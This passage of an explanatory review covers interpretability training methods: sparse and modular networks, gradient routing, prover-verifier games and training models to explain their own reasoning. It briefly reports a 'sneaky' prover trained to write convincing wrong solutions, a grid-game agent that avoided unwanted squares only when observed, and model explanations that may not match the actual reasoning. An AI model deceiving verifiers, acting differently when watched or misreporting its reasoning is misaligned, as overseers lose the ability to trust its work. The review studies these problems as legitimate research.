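One task was to follow a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Training on stories gave the model no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task. The choice of which nodes to delete had created a mechanism that the model did not use.

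Some nodes also changed their role. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names after pruning but positive for male names in the full model. In another, a node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. A third circuit lost an attention pattern. Its head attended to the earlier name in the full model but equally to every token after pruning. The pruned head still worked because the remaining nodes carried a signal almost only at names.

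The most systematic test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The researcher pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. A model can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it must have been using something close to the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these had found the second rule, since they gave the right pronoun almost no probability for same-gender pairs.

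Two details limit how far these findings count against the OpenAI circuits. First, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then need about 100 nodes. Second, pruning shrinks the hidden state, and the final normalisation scales it back up, which can make a few weak contributions look sufficient. Fixing the scaling at its original values did not fully solve this. Circuits became much larger, and they generalised better to same-gender pairs in one model but worse in another.

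The author concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. A sparse model may well have simpler mechanisms, but a small circuit is weak evidence of them if the search selects only for small size and low loss.

### Testing one weight at a time

Researchers can also test weights without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single feedforward weight to zero, left the rest of the model intact and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote a short program to describe them, such as one that checks whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

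To test a description f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applied. If L₀ is the original loss, L_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere and L_f the loss with it restored only where f applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only in the places described. In the *import* example, from the OpenAI code model, removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042 nats, and restoring it at those two words undid the whole increase. A weight passed if restoring it in the described places gave a recovery of at least 0.75, restoring it everywhere else gave at most 0.25, and the description applied to no more than half of the text. The robust figures in the table count only weights that passed reliably on ten fresh samples.

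| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because those models, both from the replication, share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the robust share more than sixfold. The ranking stayed the same whichever of four language models was the writer, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

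The rest of the network keeps running during this test, so the results don't depend on a pruned circuit. However, the test examines only one weight at a time. In the dense models, few single weights had much effect on the loss, so there was less to describe and the measurement was noisier. A dense model could contain the same mechanism spread over thousands of weights and still score near zero. The test also shows when a weight matters, such as at *import*, but not what it contributes there. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test.

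### Making a trained model sparse

The sparse models discussed so far became sparse while they were learning to predict text, so there was no finished dense version of the same network to compare them with. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models and trained them to use fewer attention links. In an ordinary attention head, every token attends at least slightly to every earlier one. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each link. The model uses the two linked tokens to compute the probability that the gate is open, and a closed gate blocks the link completely.

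They didn't choose a penalty weight in advance. They set a limit on the prediction loss and asked for as few open gates as possible:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

Training handles the limit through a multiplier, λ:

total loss = expected open gates + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

If the prediction loss is above τ, λ grows and training concentrates on prediction. If the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and training closes more gates, so the pressure for sparsity keeps rising until the loss reaches τ.

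| Model | Loss before | Limit τ | Attention links left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their limits. Their loss thus rose by about 0.02 nats for GPT-2 and 0.04 for OLMo, which raised perplexity by roughly 2% and 4%. The GPT-2 figure may understate the effect of sparsity, because the model had 1.2 million steps of further training, and a dense copy given the same training might have ended with a loss below 3.48. In a smaller experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers did train a dense copy alongside the sparse one. The two were almost equally good at finding facts in long texts. On two tests, the dense model's accuracy was 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse model's was 91.9% and 92.2%.

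Circuits in the sparse models were much smaller. On a sequence-copying task, reproducing 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the dense model and nine in the sparse one. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by the effect of changing each one alone, then kept the highest-ranked. This method is less likely than trained switches to produce a circuit the model doesn't actually use, because it doesn't search for combinations that happen to solve the task.

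### Removal or reorganisation?

Draye and colleagues conclude that sparse post-training gives GPT-2 a new organisation and does more than strip out unimportant links. They compared the most important heads before and after post-training on the pronoun-free version of the two-name task described earlier (John gives a drink to Mary) and on a task about choosing a later year. The two lists overlapped by about 40% to 50%. They also compared the open links in each sparse head with the strongest links in the same head of the dense model. These overlapped by 5% to 10%, against 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads.

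The overlap figure for heads is hard to interpret because Draye and colleagues report neither the length of the lists nor the overlap expected by chance. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists of k heads share on average a fraction k/144. If each list had ten heads, chance overlap would be 7%, and an overlap of 40% to 50% would mean that much of the original circuit had survived. The same overlap would be little better than chance if each list had 61 heads, since random lists of that length share 42% on average. A head that appears on both lists may also have changed function, as nodes did in the pruning experiments.

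The low overlap between links may have a simpler explanation. Draye and colleagues found that in later layers the dense GPT-2 directs much of its attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to move often puts its weight there. The sparse model can close gates instead, and its attention to the first token was close to zero from the sixth layer on. Many of the strongest links in the dense heads therefore probably led to the first token and carried little useful information. A sparse head could keep every useful link from the original head and still share few of its strongest links.

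Still, some evidence points to reorganisation. Draye and colleagues point out that keeping only the strongest few links per token in a trained model, with no further training, breaks its performance. So the other weights had to change to make up for the missing links. They may have formed a new algorithm, or only strengthened the signals through the remaining heads.

Some heads may change places in the ranking whenever a model trains for another million steps, so comparing the sparse model with dense copies trained for just as long, with several random seeds, would help separate the effect of the penalty from that of more training. A more direct test would apply the sparse model's pattern of open and closed gates to the original GPT-2 without retraining it. If the original could still pick the right name using only those links, it already had the mechanism, and the penalty only removed other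 links. If it couldn't, even after the remaining heads were rescaled, the sparse model must have learned a different mechanism.

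## Do modularity penalties create separate working parts?

In a sparse network, the remaining connections can still link units in any part of the network. Modularity penalties are meant to confine connections to separate groups of units, which researchers hope to study one at a time.

A "module" can be defined by structure or by function. A structural module is a set of units with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network, a definition that *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) takes from network analysis. A functional module is a part whose removal harms one ability and spares the others. Deleting a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses requires a functional module, but a penalty on weights acts only on structure.

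### Scoring a four-by-four matrix

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure structure with a score called clusterability. They sort a layer's inputs and outputs into k groups, pair each input group with an output group, and compute

C = (sum of squared weights inside the groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Weights scattered at random over k equal groups give a C of about 1/k. Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs:

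| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let inputs 1 and 2 go with outputs 1 and 2, and the rest form the other group. The squared weights inside the groups add up to 12 and those between groups to 8, so C is 12/20, or 0.6. Training then minimises

total loss = task loss − λ × C

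where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of C is −0.12 for each of the two weights that cross between groups, +0.08 for an inside weight of 2 and +0.04 for an inside weight of 1. Training therefore shrinks the crossing weights and enlarges the inside ones, unless the task loss resists. Halving the two crossing weights raises C to 12/14, or 0.86, and removing them raises it to 1.

The score also depends on the grouping. If inputs 1 and 4 are grouped with outputs 1 and 4 instead, C is 0.8, even though the weights are the same. A low score can therefore mean that the search missed a better grouping. Real layers have too many possible groupings to try each one, so researchers use approximate clustering algorithms.

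### How modular are ordinary networks?

In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and colleagues examined image classifiers with some connections pruned. They split each network's neurons into groups and measured how much connection weight ran between groups. To check whether the trained network was more modular than expected from its sparsity and mix of weights, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and repeated the measurement each time.

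Whether trained networks were more modular than their shuffles depended on the images they were trained on. Every network trained on images of clothing was more modular than all 320 of its shuffles, as were about two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, one was more modular than all its shuffles and five were less modular than all of theirs. Filan and colleagues described even the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Golechha and colleagues later found much the same in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which scored 0.6 when divided into two groups, where chance is 0.5.

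Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found that modularity also increased dramatically with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training to improve accuracy on new data. A modularity penalty could therefore look stronger or weaker than it is if the control network was trained with a different amount of dropout. They also found that grouping units by the inputs that drive them gave quite different clusters from grouping them by their effects on the output.

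All these methods group single neurons, but a network could have separate parts that correspond to mixtures of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for such parts in ordinary language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It trained three kinds of transformation to separate grammar from meaning in the hidden states, then tested them on other sentences. Grouping single neurons scored 0.33 and 0.16 on the two main measures of selectivity. Rotating the hidden states before grouping raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.67, and allowing any invertible linear map gave 0.94 and 0.66.

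So the clean groups of neurons that a penalty produces may partly reflect a separation that an ordinary network already has along other axes. But these scores measure representations, and they don't show that deleting the "grammar" part would leave the network's handling of meaning intact.

### Adding a cost for distance

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long connections cost energy and space, whereas the neurons of an artificial network have no positions at all. Liu and colleagues gave them positions on a plane and added a cost for each connection:

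total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ d × |w|

Here w is the connection's weight and d is its length, which is a fixed gap between layers plus A times the sideways distance between the two neurons. A similar term covers the neurons' offsets. If A is zero, this is the ordinary L1 penalty and favours only sparsity. Raising A also favours connections between nearby neurons.

Every 200 training steps or so, they also swapped pairs of neurons in the same layer if that shortened the connections. A swap moves each neuron along with all its weights, so the network still computes the same function. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applied the method to recurrent networks trained on 20 tasks, points out that without swaps, a network that already performs well may keep its long connections. A diagram can therefore look tidy partly because swaps moved existing groups of neurons next to each other.

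The method worked best when the task had separate parts. One network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel modules, each of which received only the inputs for its own formula. These modules ran from input to output, so deleting one could not affect the other's answer.

On another task, the network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 59. It formed three visible modules and solved every problem, but deleting any one module lowered accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors. However, a true majority of three should usually survive the loss of one voter. It seems more likely that each module supplied part of the evidence, rather than having an ability of its own, and that the network needed all three.

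With the method, accuracy stayed at 100% on this task and two other small ones, and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. Performance dropped more on some formulas. Error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 on the two-formula task and about elevenfold on a distance formula, though from only 0.00012. All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop in at most two hours.

### Clean blocks with mixed functions

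Modules that span only one layer give a much weaker guarantee. In the earlier rotation example, the units p and q each mixed black wings with hooked beaks, and the next layer could recover wings as (p + q)/√2 and beaks as (q − p)/√2. Suppose one block of a layer handles only p and another only q, with no connections between them. Clusterability is then 1, the maximum, even though each block still mixes wings with beaks.

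Deleting the clean block that handles q damages both abilities equally. For a bird with black wings and no hooked beak, the next layer then reads 0.5 for wings instead of 1, and −0.5 for beaks instead of 0.

Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a modularity penalty. They usually divided a layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, chosen before training. Starting instead from clusters that an algorithm found in the network gave no lasting benefit, which suggests that the penalty created the blocks rather than only separating groups that already existed. A small transformer could solve modular addition perfectly even when every component was fully divided into blocks.

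The researchers tested what the blocks do by running each network with only one block switched on, then with only that block switched off. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with more than 95% accuracy on every label, some blocks seemed to specialise. One was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But blocks in a network trained without the penalty also specialised, so the specialisation can't be attributed to the penalty.

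Language models showed even less sign of functional modules. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions, and hardly any blocks specialised in a category of question, with or without the penalty. The penalised model also performed worse. In GPT-2, the penalty did make blocks less interchangeable. When a single block could predict the right word on its own, usually only one or two of the four blocks could, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often could. But for 80% of the examples, no block in the penalised model could predict the word on its own.

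The penalty also led to smaller circuits in the CIFAR-10 network. After automatic pruning, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the penalised one. The penalty acted on only 1,024 connections between blocks, about 0.4% of the network's parameters, so losing those connections can't directly explain the difference. Golechha and colleagues infer that the circuits had reorganised. This is plausible, but pruning can also find small circuits that the full network doesn't use, as happened with the weight-sparse models.

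They also argue mathematically that blocks exponentially reduce the number of possible features, which would make the features easier to search. They assume that each feature stays within one block, but the penalty doesn't prevent features from spanning both blocks, like the wings and beaks in the example above.

These results replaced a more optimistic account in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), which reported that the blocks learned disjoint circuits for CIFAR-10 labels. Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025, explaining that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques hadn't scaled well.

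Building separate blocks into the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will have separate functions either. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) fixed its tests in advance, then removed six families of experts that the router seemed to reserve for particular kinds of text. Only the Arabic family qualified as a clean module. The Spanish family failed on a new set of texts because it shared experts with Arabic, and the code and mathematics families were entangled. How often the router used a group of experts did not predict whether removing the group would have a selective effect. The paper makes no claim about how common modules are in other mixture-of-experts models.

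### Sending gradients to chosen parts

A researcher can also decide in advance which part of a network should learn what. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with the stop-gradient described earlier, applied differently to different training examples. For each unit they set a mask m, usually 0 or 1, and pass on

m × h + (1 − m) × stop-gradient(h)

Both terms contain the same h, so the output is unchanged, but the gradient can flow back through the unit only if m is 1. If examples about viruses have m = 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere, errors on those examples update mainly that region. The loss has no readability term, but someone has to label at least some of the data.

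Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild them. They used gradient routing, with an added L1 penalty, to assign digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained new decoders to rebuild all the digits from only one half. The decoder for the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4. The result held across 20 runs. Ordinary training wouldn't be expected to produce this split, because an encoder trained on only one set of digits also represented the other set well.

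The effect can spread beyond the labelled data. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state across 13 layers. The words this number promoted most also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. In their explanation, called absorption, a routed unit still takes part in predicting all other text, and once it helps with related words, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

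Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew as more text was routed.

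In a larger test, the effect of deletion depended heavily on what happened to the model afterward. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted these neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general web text, and then tried to restore its knowledge by training it on two examples of hazardous biology. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, compared with the model before deletion.

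| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| The same, without the 20 routed words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the neurons multiplied perplexity on general text by about seven and harmed biology slightly less, so by the removal test they were not a separate biology module. The selective damage appeared only after the repair and was moderate, with perplexity about 20% higher on the biology texts. The repair used general text, which favored recovery on that kind of text. Deleting the same number of neurons from an ordinary model and repairing it in the same way would show how much of the remaining gap came from routing.

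Routing worked more cleanly in a small grid game with two kinds of target square, one wanted and one unwanted. Cloud and colleagues trained a separate expert for each. With only 5% of episodes labeled to show which kind of square the agent had reached, the expert for wanted squares, used alone, performed about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid unwanted squares when observed and to head for nearby ones when not.

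### Letting training choose the parts

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) describes a related method for language models that doesn't require anyone to choose the regions. The method divides the weights into small groups, such as those of one attention head, and assigns each group a share in one common module and in a module for each kind of text. If different kinds of text push a group's weights in similar directions, its share in the common module grows. If one kind dominates and pushes the weights in its own direction, the group's share in that kind's module grows, and the group then learns mainly from that text.

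Meng and colleagues trained a small model on six artificial tasks, and two Qwen3 models on six kinds of text, including code, law and biomedicine. They then removed each specialised module and measured how much the loss rose, in nats, on that module's own domain and on the others. The control used the same update rule but kept random assignments.

| Model | Assignments | Own domain | Other domains | Loss before removal |
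|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | Random | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.408 |
| 160 million parameters | Learned | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.037 | 0.011 | 1.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 0.156 | 0.011 | 1.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.030 | 0.010 | 1.657 |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 0.166 | 0.006 | 1.479 |

With learned assignments, removing a module raised perplexity by 17% to 21% on its own domain and by about 1% or less on the others. However, the model kept most of its ability in each domain, so deleting a module would not reliably remove dangerous knowledge.

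Compared with an ordinary model trained on the same data, the method that produced the modules improved predictions overall, and its average reduction in perplexity was larger than any alternative's. For both Qwen3 models, it beat the best alternative on five of the six kinds of text.

Whether this training created the modules is less clear. Random assignments made the models worse before anything was removed, so the two rows for each model differ in more than how their weights were grouped. Meng and colleagues also shuffled the learned assignments and removed weights of the same overall size. In the two smaller models, this caused less selective damage than removing the learned groups did. This confirms that the learned grouping matters, but an ordinary model might contain similar groups.

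There is some evidence that related tasks rely on shared neurons even in models that weren't trained for modularity. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) examines six such language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and identifies the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. For pairs of tasks from the same broad domain, such as language or social reasoning, these sets overlapped by 12.9% on average, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05%. To find out what Meng and colleagues' method adds, one could sort the weights of their ordinary models by the same gradient rule after training, remove the resulting groups and compare the damage.

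## Does training for checkable explanations change the reasoning or only the account of it?

Legibility training rewards a language model for writing explanations that a person or a weaker model can check. It acts on the model's text, whereas modularity penalties act on a network's weights. When a model works through a problem in writing, each step becomes input for the next, so the text is part of the computation as well as an account of it. Rewarding different text may therefore change how the model reaches its answer, or only how it describes an answer it would have reached anyway.

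### The prover-verifier game

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the prover-verifier game in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. In the 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a small model, the verifier, scores them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

Checkability requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Nobody can try every possible prover, so Kirchner and colleagues trained one to fool the verifier. A single model acts as either a helpful prover or a sneaky one, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and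 the sneaky prover earns them for wrong solutions that convince it.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is then

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

If the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 2 above average, its reward is 2. An equally convincing wrong solution gets −2, and a correct solution with a below-average score gets −1. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could separate them without learning to find mistakes.

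Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then restarts from its original weights and trains against that verifier. Only the solutions carry over between rounds, so each new verifier trains on some that fooled earlier verifiers. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

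The size of the verifier mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read.

### Accuracy and human checkers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

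Seventy-five people then judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and made 15,983 judgements in total. They became less accurate and slower as correctness-only training went on, but more accurate and faster with the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of the game. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. Training against a small model had therefore made solutions easier for people to check too, at least in school mathematics.

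People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but this result comes from a pilot with only ten judges. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone. This loss is the legibility tax:

legibility tax = accuracy when trained for correctness − accuracy when trained for checkability

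Kim and Lee put the two accuracies at about 80% and 60%, a tax of about 20 percentage points. Some of the tax may be unrelated to legibility. The helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover.

The legibility tax is consistent with training having changed the reasoning. The prover had nowhere except its solution to work the problem out in writing, so any pressure on the solution also affected that working. But Kirchner and colleagues measured only answers, verifier scores and human judgements. The prover could have calculated the same intermediate results as before and worded them differently, and they couldn't have detected this from those measurements.

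Reasoning models in wider use show a similar tension between accuracy and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the start of a larger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (ρ = −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy, so a model can do fairly well on both. These models differ in many ways besides accuracy, and the correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy any of them would lose if trained for legibility.

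### Leaving the explanation to a second model

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having a second model write the readable proof. In Kim and Lee's system, a translator does this by rewriting a frozen solver's solutions. In their decoupled game, a faithful translator earns rewards for convincing solutions that keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it, and earns rewards for convincing solutions that are wrong.

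Training the translator can't change the solver or its hidden states, so any improvement in legibility is entirely in the account of its reasoning.

The translator's account may not describe how the solver worked. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. If the solver made two mistakes that cancelled out, the translator could write a clean derivation of the same number, and the translation would still count as faithful. Someone who checks the derivation learns that the answer is right but not how the solver found it. Verbalisers that read a frozen model's hidden states can likewise misdescribe the model without changing it.

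On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the whole system on 56.9%, so adding the translator barely reduced accuracy. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored only 22.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of decoupling, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

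The evidence for legibility is much weaker. Kim and Lee ran no human study. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second of two rounds. They used Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, both small and old models by 2026 standards.

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator is supposed to keep those answers too. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for defending them convincingly. Kim and Lee reversed this in practice, so that a more convincing defence of a wrong answer got a lower reward. But a below-average verifier score was still penalized more than any above-average one, so training still pushed the translator somewhat towards making wrong answers sound plausible.

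### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Developers also use simpler rewards for readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model whose predecessor occasionally mixed English and Chinese. To prevent this, the company added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If the target language is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, language mixing got worse during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the reasoning models Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 use a similar reward.

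Mixing languages can help a model reason. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model given mathematics problems in Chinese did significantly better when it could switch languages freely than when it had to stay in one. The test restricted that model only after training, whereas DeepSeek's model could adapt to the restriction during training, which may be why its performance fell only slightly. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) also reports that controlling the language of reasoning lowers accuracy.

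The reward counts only words, so fluent English unrelated to the answer would earn the maximum score. DeepSeek measured language consistency and test scores but not hidden states, so its results can't show whether the model reasons differently or has only changed the language it reasons in.

### Explanations that track a changing model

Two studies from 2026 did look inside models, although neither used a prover-verifier game or a language reward.

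Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if someone removed the hint. The correct explanations came from the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed throughout training:

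total loss = explanation loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model's answers

The second (KL) term discourages the explanation training from changing the model's behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Late in training, the model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions, compared with about 54% when trained without the KL term.

Because of this drift, the fixed explanations no longer fully described the model. But with the KL term, the model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours conflicted, the explanation matched the current one 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it in judgements of people's conduct and in refusals of requests, where the corresponding figures were 82% and 63%.

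To test whether the changed model was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain that model's behaviour, and the copy too scored 78.5%. The changed model thus had an advantage in explaining itself. Without the KL term, this advantage disappeared, and explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

The team copied hidden states between prompts, one layer and token at a time, to find out where the explanations came from. They measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.20 in the original model, 0.53 after training without the KL term and 0.89 after training with it. Training seems to have made the explanation depend on the same hidden states as the answer.

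The original model is a poor baseline because it got only 14% to 18% of explanations right, so the test had little explanatory ability to detect. The model trained without the KL term is a better baseline. Another problem is that the 0.89 figure is for the answer given with the hint, while the explanation predicts the answer without it. For the answer without the hint, the effects were smaller, and the correlation appeared only when Guo and colleagues copied states in one direction. They can't explain this asymmetry, though the test was also noisier.

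The model's explanations changed along with its behaviour when it was trained further. After the team added training on answers to questions about invented science, without explanations, the model correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of new ones. Explanations also tracked behaviour when the added data were real conversations or examples of refusals. Explanation training continued alongside the new training in all these tests, so they leave open whether explanations would still track behaviour after it stopped.

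It is also unclear what makes coupling appear. Guo and colleagues propose that the explanations used in training must agree closely enough with the model's current behaviour. When they replaced some of the explanations with random alternatives, coupling needed about 70% agreement. But contrary to their hypothesis, a higher learning rate made behaviour drift further from the training explanations and strengthened the coupling.

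In two models that had other training mixed in, most scores on tests of general ability changed by about two points or less. But the model trained on refusals and web text lost about five points in school mathematics and 6.7 on a test of truthfulness. The web text may have caused some of that loss.

### Rewarding text that agrees with a probe

A correct prediction about the effect of a hint still says little about the steps of a calculation. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared the steps that models write with those they seem to carry out, then trained the models to bring the two together:

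reward = reward for a correct answer + 1 if the text and a probe agree

The probe predicts from hidden states whether the model is using a particular strategy. In multiplication, the strategy is to add the written partial products. For 23 × 45, this means adding 115 and 920 to get 1,035. To train the probe, the researchers changed one partial product during the calculation, for example from 115 to 118. A model that adds the partial products will then write 1,038, while a model that recalls the answer may still write 1,035.

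The other tasks were two-step factual questions, such as who the mother of a person's spouse is, and questions with a misleading hint. Hong and colleagues tested three models with eight or nine billion parameters. They intervened on the strategy before and after training and counted how often the output changed. The table covers examples where the text and the probe agreed better after training.

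| Task | Intervention | Output changed, before | Output changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Change a written partial product | 29.0% | 72.0% |
| Two-step questions | Replace the hidden state for the intermediate person | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Misleading hint | Remove the hint | 59.5% | 62.7% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that training changed how the models multiply, but changed only what they report on the other two tasks. In multiplication, the models came to depend on the partial products they wrote down, which they had often ignored before. On two-step questions, Qwen3-8B improved mostly by no longer naming an intermediate person that the probe couldn't find. On questions with hints, its largest improvement came from no longer crediting hints that hadn't influenced the answer. An overseer would probably care more about the opposite error, where a hint determines the answer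 but the explanation doesn't mention it.

The instructions may explain why multiplication was different. They required the models to write out the partial products, and the text counted as following the strategy if those products added up to the final answer. A model could hardly deny using the strategy without writing products that didn't add up to its answer, so the easiest way to earn both parts of the reward was to start adding the products.

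The jump from 29% to 72% probably overstates the change. The researchers chose these examples because the probe's output or the text had changed, and they had trained the probe on the same kind of intervention, so selection alone would likely have produced some increase. The changes on the full test set followed the same pattern but were smaller. The stable rates on the other tasks are weaker evidence than they look, since a model could change its method and still respond to an intervention just as often.

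Agreement also generally improved when Hong and colleagues measured it with tools other than the probe, such as attention patterns for multiplication, which suggests that the models didn't just learn to satisfy the probe. There was little sign that training hurt accuracy, which never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points on the two factual tasks and rose by 0.7 to 18.5 points in multiplication, depending on the model and training method.

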